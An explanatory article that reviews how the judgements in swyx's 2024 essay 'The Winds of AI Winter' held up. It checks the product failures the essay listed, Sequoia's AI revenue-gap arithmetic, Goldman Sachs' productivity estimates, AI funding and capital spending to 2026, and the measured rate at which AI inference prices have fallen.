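# Latent Space's "The Winds of AI Winter" (July 2024) and how its judgements held up

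## What the essay argued, and what became of the failures it listed

*The Winds of AI Winter* is an essay about whether the AI boom was close to its end. The newsletter Latent Space published it in July 2024, about twenty months after OpenAI set off the boom by releasing ChatGPT. Its author, Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx, was a derivatives trader and an equities analyst before he moved into software. The profile *swyx*, on the site of AI Engineer, the conference company he runs, credits him with describing a new profession in his 2023 essay *The Rise of the AI Engineer*. AI engineers, in this sense, are developers who build products on models that other companies have trained. They are Latent Space's audience, and swyx addressed the conclusion of *The Winds of AI Winter* to them.

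On 2 August 2024, swyx and his co-host Alessio Fanelli, an investor at Decibel Partners, reviewed the same quarter in the Latent Space podcast *The Winds of AI Winter (Q2 Four Wars Recap)*. The "Four Wars" are swyx's way of sorting AI news into fights over scarce resources. One is over computing power, between companies with many GPUs (the chips that train and run models) and companies with few. The others are over good training data, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and the tools that feed documents to a model and keep it working inside a product. He came up with the scheme for a recap of 2023, while trying to work out why some news lasts longer.

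An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Two are usually counted, and in both, funding fell after the technology had disappointed. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980, after a harsh report by the mathematician James Lighthill and a decade of promises that researchers could not keep, including Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a human can do. The second ran from about 1987 to 1993. Expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, had failed to scale, and neural networks still learned slowly and made many mistakes.

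Moods are hard to measure, so it is more useful to define an AI winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. A bad season for products or a drop in a few share prices does not meet that definition.

### How the argument runs

swyx began with a mood. "The vibes have shifted," he wrote, and admitted that he could not say precisely how or why. He then listed what had gone wrong, mostly in the previous three months. Users were dropping ChatGPT. Google's AI search summaries were making a fool of the company. Microsoft, Figma and McDonald's had each announced or tested an AI feature and then withdrawn it. Several start-ups had lost their leaders, two AI gadgets had flopped, and the reputations of two admired young companies, Cognition and Harvey, had slipped.

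swyx granted that each failure, taken alone, could be a temporary misstep by people doing their best with complicated systems, but he read them together as signs of "a fundamentally unhealthy industry dynamic", at best dishonest and at worst on the brink of a winter. He chose the items because they had gone wrong and did not compare them with launches that had gone well, so the list cannot show that failure had become more common.

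He then turned to criticisms by Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital that spending on AI infrastructure far exceeded what AI earned. He thought most of the arguments on both sides were poor and did not take a side. He called the models "mindblowing" and said that money for chips was plentiful, infrastructure was improving and costs were falling, but he could not find a proportionate rise in revenue and productivity in the rest of the economy. He compared this with the stock market, where five companies accounted for 96% of the S&P 500's gains that year. He wrote that it was the job of AI engineers to close the gap between what models could do and what products did, and he ended the essay with "Time to build, or else AI Winter is coming."

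The diagnosis had outside support from Evans's *The AI summer*, which swyx recommended as the more balanced account. Evans pointed to the consulting firm Accenture, which had boasted of $300 million of generative AI work across 300 projects. These averaged $1 million each, so they were pilots. Large companies were trying the technology out, but few had deployed it.

The warning has no date or probability, and a footnote even puts the industry "in full swing of AI Summer", citing the thousands of non-researchers at AI conferences and hackathons. The warning is also conditional, which makes it hard to refute. Events would clearly count against it only if engineers failed to build useful products and investors kept paying anyway. If products improve and no winter comes, swyx was right, but so was anyone who said flatly that no winter was near. The claims behind the warning can be tested. They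 differ from the story of the two earlier winters in an important way, because swyx was complaining about weak products and benefits that reached too few people, not about the technology.

### When it appeared, and what changed afterwards

The essay's exact publication date is uncertain, but it was out by 22 July 2024. Wong's *AI Summer or Winter?*, a reader's summary that quotes the essay's closing line, has that date in its web address.

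swyx seems to have edited the text after that. His entry on Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, ends with the remark that the company "then announced" a $100 million raise, and Pereyra and Weinberg (2024), in *Harvey Raises Series C*, made that announcement on 23 July. (The press had known of the planned round since early July, so the remark could conceivably refer to a leak.) An edit would not be out of character. On the podcast swyx mentioned changing a line about synthetic data after the email version had already gone out.

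Wong also reported that ChatGPT's growth had been "level (0%)" over the quarter, but the essay in its present form contains no such claim. This second discrepancy is harder to settle. Swyx may have removed the claim, but a misreading seems more likely. The essay quotes a user whose reliance on GPT-4 had gone from 100% "to almost 0% in the last 3 months", and links to an earlier issue, Latent Space's *The Unbundling of ChatGPT (Feb 2024 Recap)* (2024), in which swyx asked whether ChatGPT had grown at all in the past year. Wong linked to the same issue right beside the remark about flat growth. Wong also credited the line about the future being unevenly distributed to Isaac Asimov, though it is usually attributed to William Gibson, so the summary is not very careful.

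### ChatGPT

Early in 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT had stopped growing. It had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nine months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same number. TheWrap's *ChatGPT’s Growth Is Flatlining* used estimates from the traffic firm SimilarWeb, which showed web visits falling 11%, from 1.8 billion in May 2023 to 1.6 billion in January 2024. In the February recap, swyx also described a poll of his followers in which about 38% said they would be very disappointed to lose ChatGPT, just under the 40% that start-ups often take as a sign that a product has found its market. He warned that his followers were unusually keen on ChatGPT's rivals.

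The slump ended within weeks of the essay, if not before. At the end of August 2024, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, reported OpenAI's count of more than 200 million weekly users, twice the figure from the previous November. Gülen (2025), in *400M users and counting*, reported that the number had doubled again, to 400 million, in under six months. In October 2025 Altman put it at 800 million. Weekly users are a different measure from web visits, which miss people who use the phone app, but an eightfold rise in two years is not stagnation on any measure.

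Some people did cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. On the podcast, Fanelli said he had dropped his a while before, and swyx described people on Twitter doing the same. Their reason was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that swyx considered the best in the world on hard benchmarks and coding. He called this the beginning of a world that no longer revolved around OpenAI. A good part of the "vibe shift" was therefore customers switching suppliers. Because they were still paying for AI, their cancellations are poor evidence of a coming winter.

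In the same entry, swyx mentioned a rumour that OpenAI would lose $5 billion in 2024. The figure came from The Information's *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, which analysed internal financial data. It held up. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI itself expected to lose about that much, even though its monthly revenue had reached $300 million in August.

### Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Recall

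Both of these came from large companies that could afford to try again, and both did.

Google introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, across the United States in May 2024, and within days some included advice to put glue on pizza. swyx's whole assessment was the word "bad", written four times. Google kept the feature and extended it to other countries, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported more than 2 billion monthly users. That number is good evidence that Google did not retreat, but much weaker evidence that the summaries became reliable, because people who search on Google get them without asking.

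Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen so that the user can search for anything that appeared on it. Security researchers pointed out that thieves or malware could also search the snapshots. Microsoft pulled the feature in June 2024, days before its planned release. swyx called this "cancelling", which turned out to be too strong, because Microsoft rebuilt Recall with encryption, made it opt-in, and released it in April 2025 on a newer class of PCs.

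### Cognition and Devin

Devin is an AI agent that writes and repairs software with little supervision. Its maker, Cognition, demonstrated it in the spring of 2024. According to swyx, it became the most hyped AI demo of the year and earned the company a $2 billion valuation before critics partly debunked it. He also pointed readers to Cognition's talk at his own conference. Imitators followed quickly, including an open-source copy called OpenDevin. Devin had solved 14% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs from public software projects, and two rivals soon beat that score.

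The entry on Cognition has held up worse than any other on the list. *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* (Rojas, 2026) traced three funding rounds in 2026 alone, and Cognition published its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) during that time. The May and September run rates come from Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and the December one from a later post by Cognition (2026).

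| Round | Valuation | Revenue run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 |

Investors tripled Cognition's valuation in about half a year, and almost all of the increase matches growth in revenue, as the last column shows. The valuation was already very high relative to sales, though, and a valuation of more than fifty times revenue depends on years of further growth. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry whom swyx had dismissed in the essay as a "media personality", was still unconvinced in November 2026. Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*, quoted him asking why the company needed $5 billion, the sum then under discussion. The revenue figures are Cognition's own and don't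 show what it spends to earn that revenue.

swyx has since changed sides, in a manner of speaking. Turing Post, in a profile of Cognition, recounted how he joined the company and argued that coding agents were a trillion-dollar inevitability, and swyx, in *A note from the present*, refers to "my work at Cognition". His sceptical entry dates from before the job. Anything he has written about Devin since then comes from an interested party.

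### Harvey

Swyx wrote that venture capitalists, "even big ones", had turned on the OpenAI-backed Harvey, and that customers privately agreed with them. He did not name any of them. SiliconANGLE's *Legal AI startup Harvey reportedly seeking $100M in funding at $1.5B valuation* (2024) relayed a report that the company had first hoped to raise $600 million, partly to buy the legal data firm vLex, before lowering its target to $100 million. In the week of the essay, AINews (2024) recorded members of Latent Space's chat server discussing whether Harvey was a "smoke and mirrors company" and worrying that start-ups serving a single profession depended too much on the big AI labs. Evans thought language models were already very useful for coding and marketing but much less so for lawyers.

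Harvey closed its smaller round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, which doubled to $3 billion seven months later. By then, according to Fortune (2025), the company had more than $50 million in annual recurring revenue, and it had grown from 40 customers to 235 over 2024. Sequoia Capital, whose doubts about the industry's revenue take up a good part of the essay, led the $3 billion round. In June 2025, Sternlicht (2025) reported that Harvey had raised another $300 million at a valuation of $5 billion.

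So investors' reluctance was either temporary or never as widespread as swyx suggested. Customer counts don't settle whether the private complaints were justified, because a law firm can sign a contract because its competitors have, and the counts don't show how much its lawyers use the software or whether they trust it. Renewal rates would be better evidence.

### The failures that lasted

Two gadgets on the list were AI devices meant to be separate from the phone. Humane sold a $699 pin that owners wore on the chest and talked to. Rabbit sold the R1, a $199 handheld that had been a favourite at the CES trade show in January 2024. Reviewers found both slow and unreliable, and a phone could already do most of what they did. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million and switched off the service, so the pins lost nearly all their functions. Rabbit was still releasing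 new software for the R1 in September 2025, but the device never found a mass market.

Inflection, Adept and Stability AI also failed to recover and become the leading independent model developers they had wanted to be. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and owned about 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft then hired most of its team without buying the company, and Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept. Stability AI lost its chief executive and the main researchers behind its image generator.

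swyx had first reacted to the Inflection and Stability news a few months before the essay, in a conversation with the podcaster NLW that Latent Space republished. He was calmer then. He expected some consolidation and called the trouble "a brief cold front", not a winter. NLW went further and argued that failures like these are what venture capital normally produces. There were perhaps 25 or 30 credible platforms for building a chatbot, he pointed out, and no market could support them all, so many would die even if demand for chatbots were enormous. Fanelli's reading was that owning a lot of chips does not make a business.

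That account fits the later record better than the July diagnosis does. When a product failed for good, a larger company usually already offered much the same thing or soon did. Inflection's engineers went to Microsoft and Adept's went to Amazon, and both groups kept working on AI with bigger budgets. Researchers who lost their funding in the 1970s and 1980s often had no such place to go.

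## Would the spending pay for itself?

Microsoft and Amazon could absorb the staff of struggling start-ups because they were already spending enormous sums on AI. The most serious doubts in swyx's essay were about that spending, and came from David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, and a Goldman Sachs research report.

### Cahn's sum

In Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, published in June 2024, Cahn estimated how much customers would have to pay for AI products before the companies buying the chips got their money back. He started with the expected run rate of data-centre chip sales at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. TechSpot's *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue* gives this as $150 billion. Chips are about half the cost of a data centre, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. He then assumed that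 the business renting the computing power needs a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of its revenue is left after it has paid for the computing, and doubled the figure again to $600 billion.

Cahn then subtracted the revenue that AI might bring in. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. A few more companies brought the total to about $100 billion, leaving a gap of $500 billion. He said he had assumed these revenues "generously", and actual revenues were much lower. OpenAI, far ahead of every other AI start-up, was earning $3.4 billion a year, and the handful of others that were growing had not reached $100 million. Based on what AI companies were earning, the gap was probably closer to $600 billion.

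The gap had also grown quickly. Nine months earlier, in *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn had done the same calculation with an Nvidia run rate of $50 billion and found a gap of $125 billion.

The sum is rough, with errors in both directions. It includes no profit for the cloud companies that own the data centres. swyx described the first doubling as a 50% margin for the data centre, but it only covers costs. On the other hand, the sum leaves out money that chips earn in ways nobody labels as AI revenue, such as choosing which advertisements people see. swyx passed on a version of this objection from Vipul Ved Prakash of the cloud company Together AI, who thought the debate had left out older kinds of machine learning.

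Cahn had heard chips compared to railways, which lost money for their builders but later benefited the whole economy, and he partly agreed. But he argued that the owner of the only track between two cities can set the price, while anyone with enough money can open another data centre and undercut the rest. Track also keeps its value for decades, whereas a chip loses much of its value when Nvidia releases a better one. He expected the harm to fall mainly on investors and thought start-ups would gain from cheap computing. This is a milder forecast than an AI winter, although investors who lose a lot of money usually stop investing for a while.

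### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

swyx's main objection was to a missing word. In 2023 Cahn had written that one year's chips would need to generate $200 billion of "lifetime revenue", that is, revenue over all the years in which the chips are in use. The word "lifetime" was gone from the 2024 version. Cahn was therefore subtracting one year's income from a bill that the industry could pay off over several years.

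swyx was right about this, and the mistake spread. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* put the wrong reading into its headline, and so did TechSpot. Cahn has since restored the word. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, describes the result as the lifetime revenue required by "a single year of CapEx", or capital spending.

Suppose that chips earn money for five years. The 2024 purchases then require revenue of $120 billion a year, not $600 billion, and Cahn's assumed revenue of $100 billion nearly covers that. But companies buy chips every year. After five years of equal purchases, five sets of chips are running at once, each requiring $120 billion a year, so the industry again needs $600 billion a year. The objection therefore changes when the industry needs the revenue, but not how much it eventually needs each year. If spending keeps rising, that amount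 rises too.

Cahn's later figures allow a more realistic version of this calculation. He put the lifetime revenue required from each year's purchases at $200 billion for 2023, $600 billion for 2024, $840 billion for 2025 and $1.5 trillion for 2026, a little over $3 trillion in total. If the chips earn revenue evenly over five years, the amount required was about $160 billion in 2024 and is about $630 billion in 2026. If they earn for only three years, the 2026 figure is $980 billion. Cahn had argued that buyers overestimated how well their chips would hold their value. swyx answered that old chips often move to inference (answering users' requests) once they are no longer good enough for training, which is a reason to expect a longer life.

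### The argument inside Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs asked more broadly whether AI would be useful enough to justify its cost. Its report *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, eds., 2024) is best known for an interview with Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. Covello expected the infrastructure to cost more than $1 trillion over several years and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" Early internet companies had been cheaper than the businesses they replaced. Amazon, for example, could undercut Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to maintain. But Covello thought AI was an extremely expensive way to replace low-wage work, and he doubted that its costs would fall far enough to change that.

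The economists in the report disagreed about how much AI would raise American output over ten years, which is easier to check. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected a small gain. He estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within a decade, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27% on average. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, he calculated a productivity gain of at most 0.66%, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder to learn. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers saved 56%, because the programming task was unusually simple.

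Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs thought that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks. He also counted gains that Acemoglu had left out, from displaced workers moving to other jobs and from new kinds of work. Briggs found that these two differences explained more than 80% of his disagreement with Acemoglu.

| Estimate over ten years | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in US productivity | about 0.5% | about 9% |
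| Rise in US GDP | 0.9% | 6.1% |

swyx gave the productivity figures and labelled them as GDP, which makes the two sides look further apart than they were. The productivity estimates differ by a factor of about eighteen and the GDP estimates by a factor of about seven. The mistake is easy to make, because the relation between the two measures runs in opposite directions. Acemoglu's GDP figure is the higher of his two because he added the effect of extra investment. Briggs's is the lower of his because it allows for slow adoption up to 2034, while his productivity figure assumes that companies have fully adopted AI.

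These estimates matter for Cahn's sum because customers will not go on paying more for AI than they gain from it. The American economy was worth roughly $29 trillion in 2024, so Acemoglu's 0.9% gain would be about $260 billion a year, well short of $600 billion, while Briggs's 6.1% would be nearly $1.8 trillion. The comparison is loose, since AI companies sell worldwide and can take revenue from older products without making the economy larger. Still, even the spending of 2024 was hard to justify on Acemoglu's estimate, though not on Briggs's.

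swyx praised the report for printing three of Covello's colleagues who disagreed with him, and complained that most people quoting it had not read that far. That was fair. The software analyst Kash Rangan, for instance, thought this round of spending more promising than earlier ones because rich companies with huge customer bases were leading it.

### Was the gap closing?

In a footnote to the Latent Space essay, swyx conceded that the revenue gap was real but said it was smaller than Cahn thought and "closing fast". He noted that OpenAI's revenue had risen 700% in 2023 and doubled again in the first half of 2024, that Anthropic's was up 680% in a year, and that the music generator Suno's had gone from nothing to $15 million in six months. He admitted that he was comparing hundreds of millions of dollars with Cahn's hundreds of billions.

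Cahn's method still works with new figures. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. The annual run rate for data centres is therefore $430 billion. The run rates below for June 2025 and July 2026 are worked backwards from Cahn's published totals.

| Date of the sum | Nvidia's data-centre run rate | Cost of the data centres | Lifetime revenue required |
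|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $430 billion | $860 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Cahn prefers Nvidia's forecast for its coming fourth quarter, which is $130 billion this time. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this quarter contains an extra week, so multiplying it by four would overstate a year's sales. Corrected for that week, the forecast implies that companies will eventually need about $1.8 trillion in revenue every year if they keep buying at this rate.

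Forecasts of capital spending lead to similar totals. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* has a baseline of $765 billion for AI in 2026, and IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* gives about $940 billion. Doubling these for the 50% margin gives $1.5 trillion to $1.9 trillion. The Goldman figure is not independent support, though, because the bank also derived it from expected Nvidia sales. Cahn now suspects that his method gives too low an answer, because it misses chips that other companies design, such as Google's, and memory has become much more expensive.

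AI revenue has grown enormously too. In late 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn $20 billion between them that year, while other companies, mostly Amazon and Microsoft, were spending about $100 billion a year on data centres for them. Anthropic alone earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of $68 billion. The latest comparable figure for OpenAI is a run rate of about $25 billion in February 2026, from *Demand and the Revenue Gap*, an anonymous wiki page that cites its sources. Together the two run rates come to about $93 billion, and OpenAI's has probably grown since February. In September, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that the whole AI industry had reached $100 billion of revenue in four years, while online business software had taken fifteen, according to 董静's *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*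 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

In dollars, swyx was clearly wrong. With about $100 billion of revenue against the $1.7 trillion required, Cahn's gap has grown from $500 billion to about $1.6 trillion. Even if the cost is spread over five years, the industry needs about $630 billion in 2026 and is more than $500 billion short. As a proportion of the revenue required, however, the gap has narrowed a good deal. In June 2024 OpenAI's revenue was 0.6% of what Cahn's calculation required. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than 5% of the requirement, even though it has nearly tripled.

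The proportion may be the more useful measure because it shows which side is growing faster. When the Dwarkesh Podcast essay appeared, the two companies' revenue had roughly tripled each year for two years. If AI revenue kept tripling each year and spending stayed where it is, revenue would reach $1.7 trillion in a little over two and a half years. Neither assumption is safe, since few businesses have grown at that rate from a base of $100 billion, and spending has changed every year since ChatGPT came out.

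### What the customers' money pays for

Anthropic, a leading AI company, is close to covering its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, only about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the one before. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Cahn's 2023 warning that the industry was building too much capacity, which would lead to a glut, because buyers have little reason to pay extra for computing during a glut.

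The company's headline losses look far worse. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put its net loss for the first nine months of the year at $104 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. But $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements and not money spent on running the business. The company's commitments are a better reason for concern. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about thirteen times its present yearly revenue, and $70 billion of it falls due within twelve months. It can afford this only if it keeps growing, and its growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. (Kept up for a year, 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by more than four.)

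Cahn has become more impressed but still has doubts. At the end of 2025 he wrote in *AI in 2026* that AI revenue was still in the tens of billions, against trillions of planned investment over five years, and that large companies were struggling to put AI to work by themselves. In July 2026 he wrote that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth, and that coding tools had given data centres a clearer way to earn money. But he thought the industry needed another advance as large as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, or OpenAI's reasoning model o1, to justify the investment.

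Covello has moved in the other direction, at least on profits. *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his admission that he had underestimated both the technology and its popularity with consumers, which he called "magnificent". He had also expected the big cloud companies to cut their spending once their shares fell behind, but they raised it. Even so, he thought the industry was further from profit than it had been two years earlier, because it had spent so much more. He said chip makers were keeping almost all the gains while their customers lost money, which he had never seen in sixteen years of covering the chip industry. Nvidia's accounts support his point about chip makers, showing net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter.

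Covello's main question is whether the businesses that use AI make or save money from it. The evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence on sales. Lichtenberg cited MIT research in which 95% of organisations reported no return on their AI pilots. He also cited a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY in which 99% of companies had lost money through AI-related risks, on average $4.4 million each. But pilots are small trials that often end before they could pay off, and a company can lose $4.4 million to AI's mistakes and still make money from AI overall. Both results also date from before most of Anthropic's growth. A June 2026 finding by the consulting company Cognizant is harder to discount. Cognizant judged that AI was already disrupting 93% of jobs, six years earlier than it had projected, but that the expected productivity gains had not appeared. Cognizant sells help with adopting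 technology, so it has an interest in finding that companies need that help.

The experiments that Acemoglu relied on found large savings on single tasks, but companies seem to have difficulty turning these into company-wide savings. Covello said that many had set AI agents to work on data that was not ready for them. His more optimistic colleague George Lee saw a leap in productivity, but mainly at companies built around AI from the start. Spending is just as uneven, with the average American company spending $12 per employee a month on AI and the top 1% spending $7,000, according to the Andreessen Horowitz podcast. swyx's complaint in 2024 that the benefits were reaching too few people is still fairly accurate.

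Lee also thought that AI infrastructure would cost $7 trillion or $8 trillion in total, and that to repay this, AI would have to create new economic activity, not just take profits from existing businesses. The figures from 2024 suggest how much, since a requirement of $1.7 trillion a year is nearly the whole gain that Briggs, the optimist, expected AI to bring to the American economy by 2034.

### Did the money dry up?

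At the end of 2024, swyx thought investors were losing patience with pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In Latent Space's *2024 Year in Review*, he said funding for it was "effectively drying up, kind of". OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, and he had heard that it wanted more. He connected the tighter funding with the arrival of models that do more of their computing while they answer. A company has to pay for pre-training before it has anything to sell, but it can charge customers for the computing behind each answer, plus a margin. swyx found it convenient that the technology had changed just as money for large training runs was getting scarce.

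His point about costs was good, but the shortage did not last. Private AI companies raised $225.8 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total and about half of all start-up funding worldwide, according to Crunchbase figures on the Longterm Wiki. In 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion in a single round, almost seventeen times the amount that had disappointed it, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Dwarkesh Patel calculated on his podcast that these rounds alone would cover what the two companies spent on computing that year. Companies raise money for all their work at once, so the totals don't show how much went to pre-training, but they do show that a lab could raise the money to do more of it if it wanted to.

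Capital spending rose just as steeply. Investment would have had to fall by half to count as an AI winter. The analyst vinays put the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $400 billion in 2025, and the companies' guidance for 2026 at between $630 billion and $725 billion, which would be an increase of more than half.

The source of the money has changed. In 2024 the big cloud companies could pay for data centres largely out of their profits. IEEE ComSoc cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that all of them will spend more cash than their businesses bring in. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that they will issue about $400 billion of debt in 2027, enough to pay for more than a third of their infrastructure. Lenders have started to charge for the risk. The extra interest these companies pay on ten-year bonds has risen from between 0.4 and 0.75 percentage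 points to more than 0.9.

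## Did the price of AI fall tenfold every four months?

Whether the spending pays off also depends on how fast AI gets cheaper to use. Covello thought the industry was too confident that costs would fall. swyx replied "Bruh. Bruh." in one footnote to the Latent Space essay, and in another he referred anyone who doubted that inference costs were falling to recent technical work. He gave a figure for the rate of decline on the podcast.

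In the podcast version of Latent Space's *The Winds of AI Winter*, swyx described a chart of the price of each model against its capability. The price frontier on such a chart consists of the models that have no cheaper rival at least as capable. He had drawn the frontier for March and April 2024, when Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku gave the most capability for the money. He drew it again in late July and said "the whole thing has moved". He estimated that the price of a given level of capability was now falling tenfold every four months. His earlier figure was every twelve months, roughly the time it had taken for the price of GPT-3's level of capability to fall that far.

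A tenfold fall every four months is a thousandfold fall every year, so work that cost $1,000 in July 2024 would cost $1 a year later and a tenth of a cent the year after that. swyx had only two snapshots to extrapolate from. He was impressed by how closely the models kept to a narrow band on the chart, but the band shows only that companies charge similar prices for similar models, and it can't be used to predict how fast prices will fall next.

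### The spring of 2024

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a study of prices with the data needed to repeat swyx's comparison. The table gives the cheapest model available at the end of April 2024, and at the end of July, that could match an older model's score. Prices are per million tokens, with about three input tokens for each output token.

| Score to match | April 2024 | July 2024 | Fall |
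|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on MATH-500 (mathematics) | $15.00 | $0.26 | 58-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | $15.00 | $0.26 | 58-fold |
| GPT-4 on MMLU (general knowledge) | $15.00 | $2.19 | 7-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | $15.00 | $3.50 | 4-fold |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $0.50 | $0.13 | 4-fold |

At swyx's rate, prices should fall 5.6-fold in three months, which is in the middle of these results, so he read his chart about right. But both 58-fold falls come from GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released on 18 July, shortly before swyx redrew the frontier. A day earlier, the cheapest model with that mathematics score cost $7.50, still half the April price. When prices fall in jumps like this, the rate between two snapshots depends heavily on their dates.

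### How long the rate lasted

Epoch AI looked at six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for instance, fell 40-fold a year. Even the fastest decline was slightly slower than swyx's figure of tenfold every four months, which is a thousandfold a year.

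That top figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and scored 53%. In December, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 got the same score for $0.12 per million. The price therefore fell 62-fold in seven months, or tenfold every 3.9 months. The price of matching GPT-4o in mathematics fell almost as fast.

But Phi 4 did not match GPT-4o on MMLU, where it scored below even the original GPT-4. The trend is also based on just four models, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest price drops were all recent and might not last.

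The price of AI did not fall tenfold every four months. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Stanford's AI Index gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, according to Silicon Canals. Epoch AI gives exactly the same range, so the Index is probably repeating Epoch's study and not adding independent evidence for a faster rate.

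*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), another Epoch AI report, provides a better test. It measured the cost of reaching a given score instead of the price of a token, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the cost had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) and slowest in games (7- to 10-fold). The average is equivalent to a tenfold fall every eleven months, so the figure swyx discarded was much closer than its replacement.

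Timing also helps to explain swyx's mistake. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) wrote that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggested that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. swyx measured the price of GPT-4's abilities while that premium was disappearing, as competitors caught up in the spring of 2024. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, recalled that no other lab had beaten GPT-4 by the end of 2023, and counted 18 organisations that had done so a year later.

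The slowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which used a method economists have long applied to computer prices. It combined 21,024 list prices with capability estimates from 4,605 benchmark scores to calculate how the price of a model of fixed capability changed each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when the data first included cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

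Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. Roodman followed the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. This can't explain all of it, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model of above-median capability and found a fall of only 37% a year. But when Zhu gave more weight to popular models, using the 56 models whose 2025 usage is known, prices fell about 21-fold a year. That sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests the 40% figure may understate what customers gained.

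| Measurement | Period | Fall per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| swyx, price frontier | spring to July 2024 | 1,000-fold | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cheapest token price for a score | three years to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 months |
| Roodman, cheapest cost of a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Zhu, token prices across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

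### Would better models push prices back up?

After swyx described his chart, Fanelli asked whether the next generation of models would reverse the trend by being more capable and more expensive, or whether prices were falling so fast only because new frontier models had become rarer. swyx said he was stumped.

A new model can't make an existing level of capability more expensive unless companies withdraw their older models, but it can raise the price of the best model available. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cost several times as much per token as GPT-4o, and Willison noted that the strongest version came only with a $200 monthly subscription. He doubted that free access to the best models would return. Zhu found that the average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year even as the price of a fixed capability fell.

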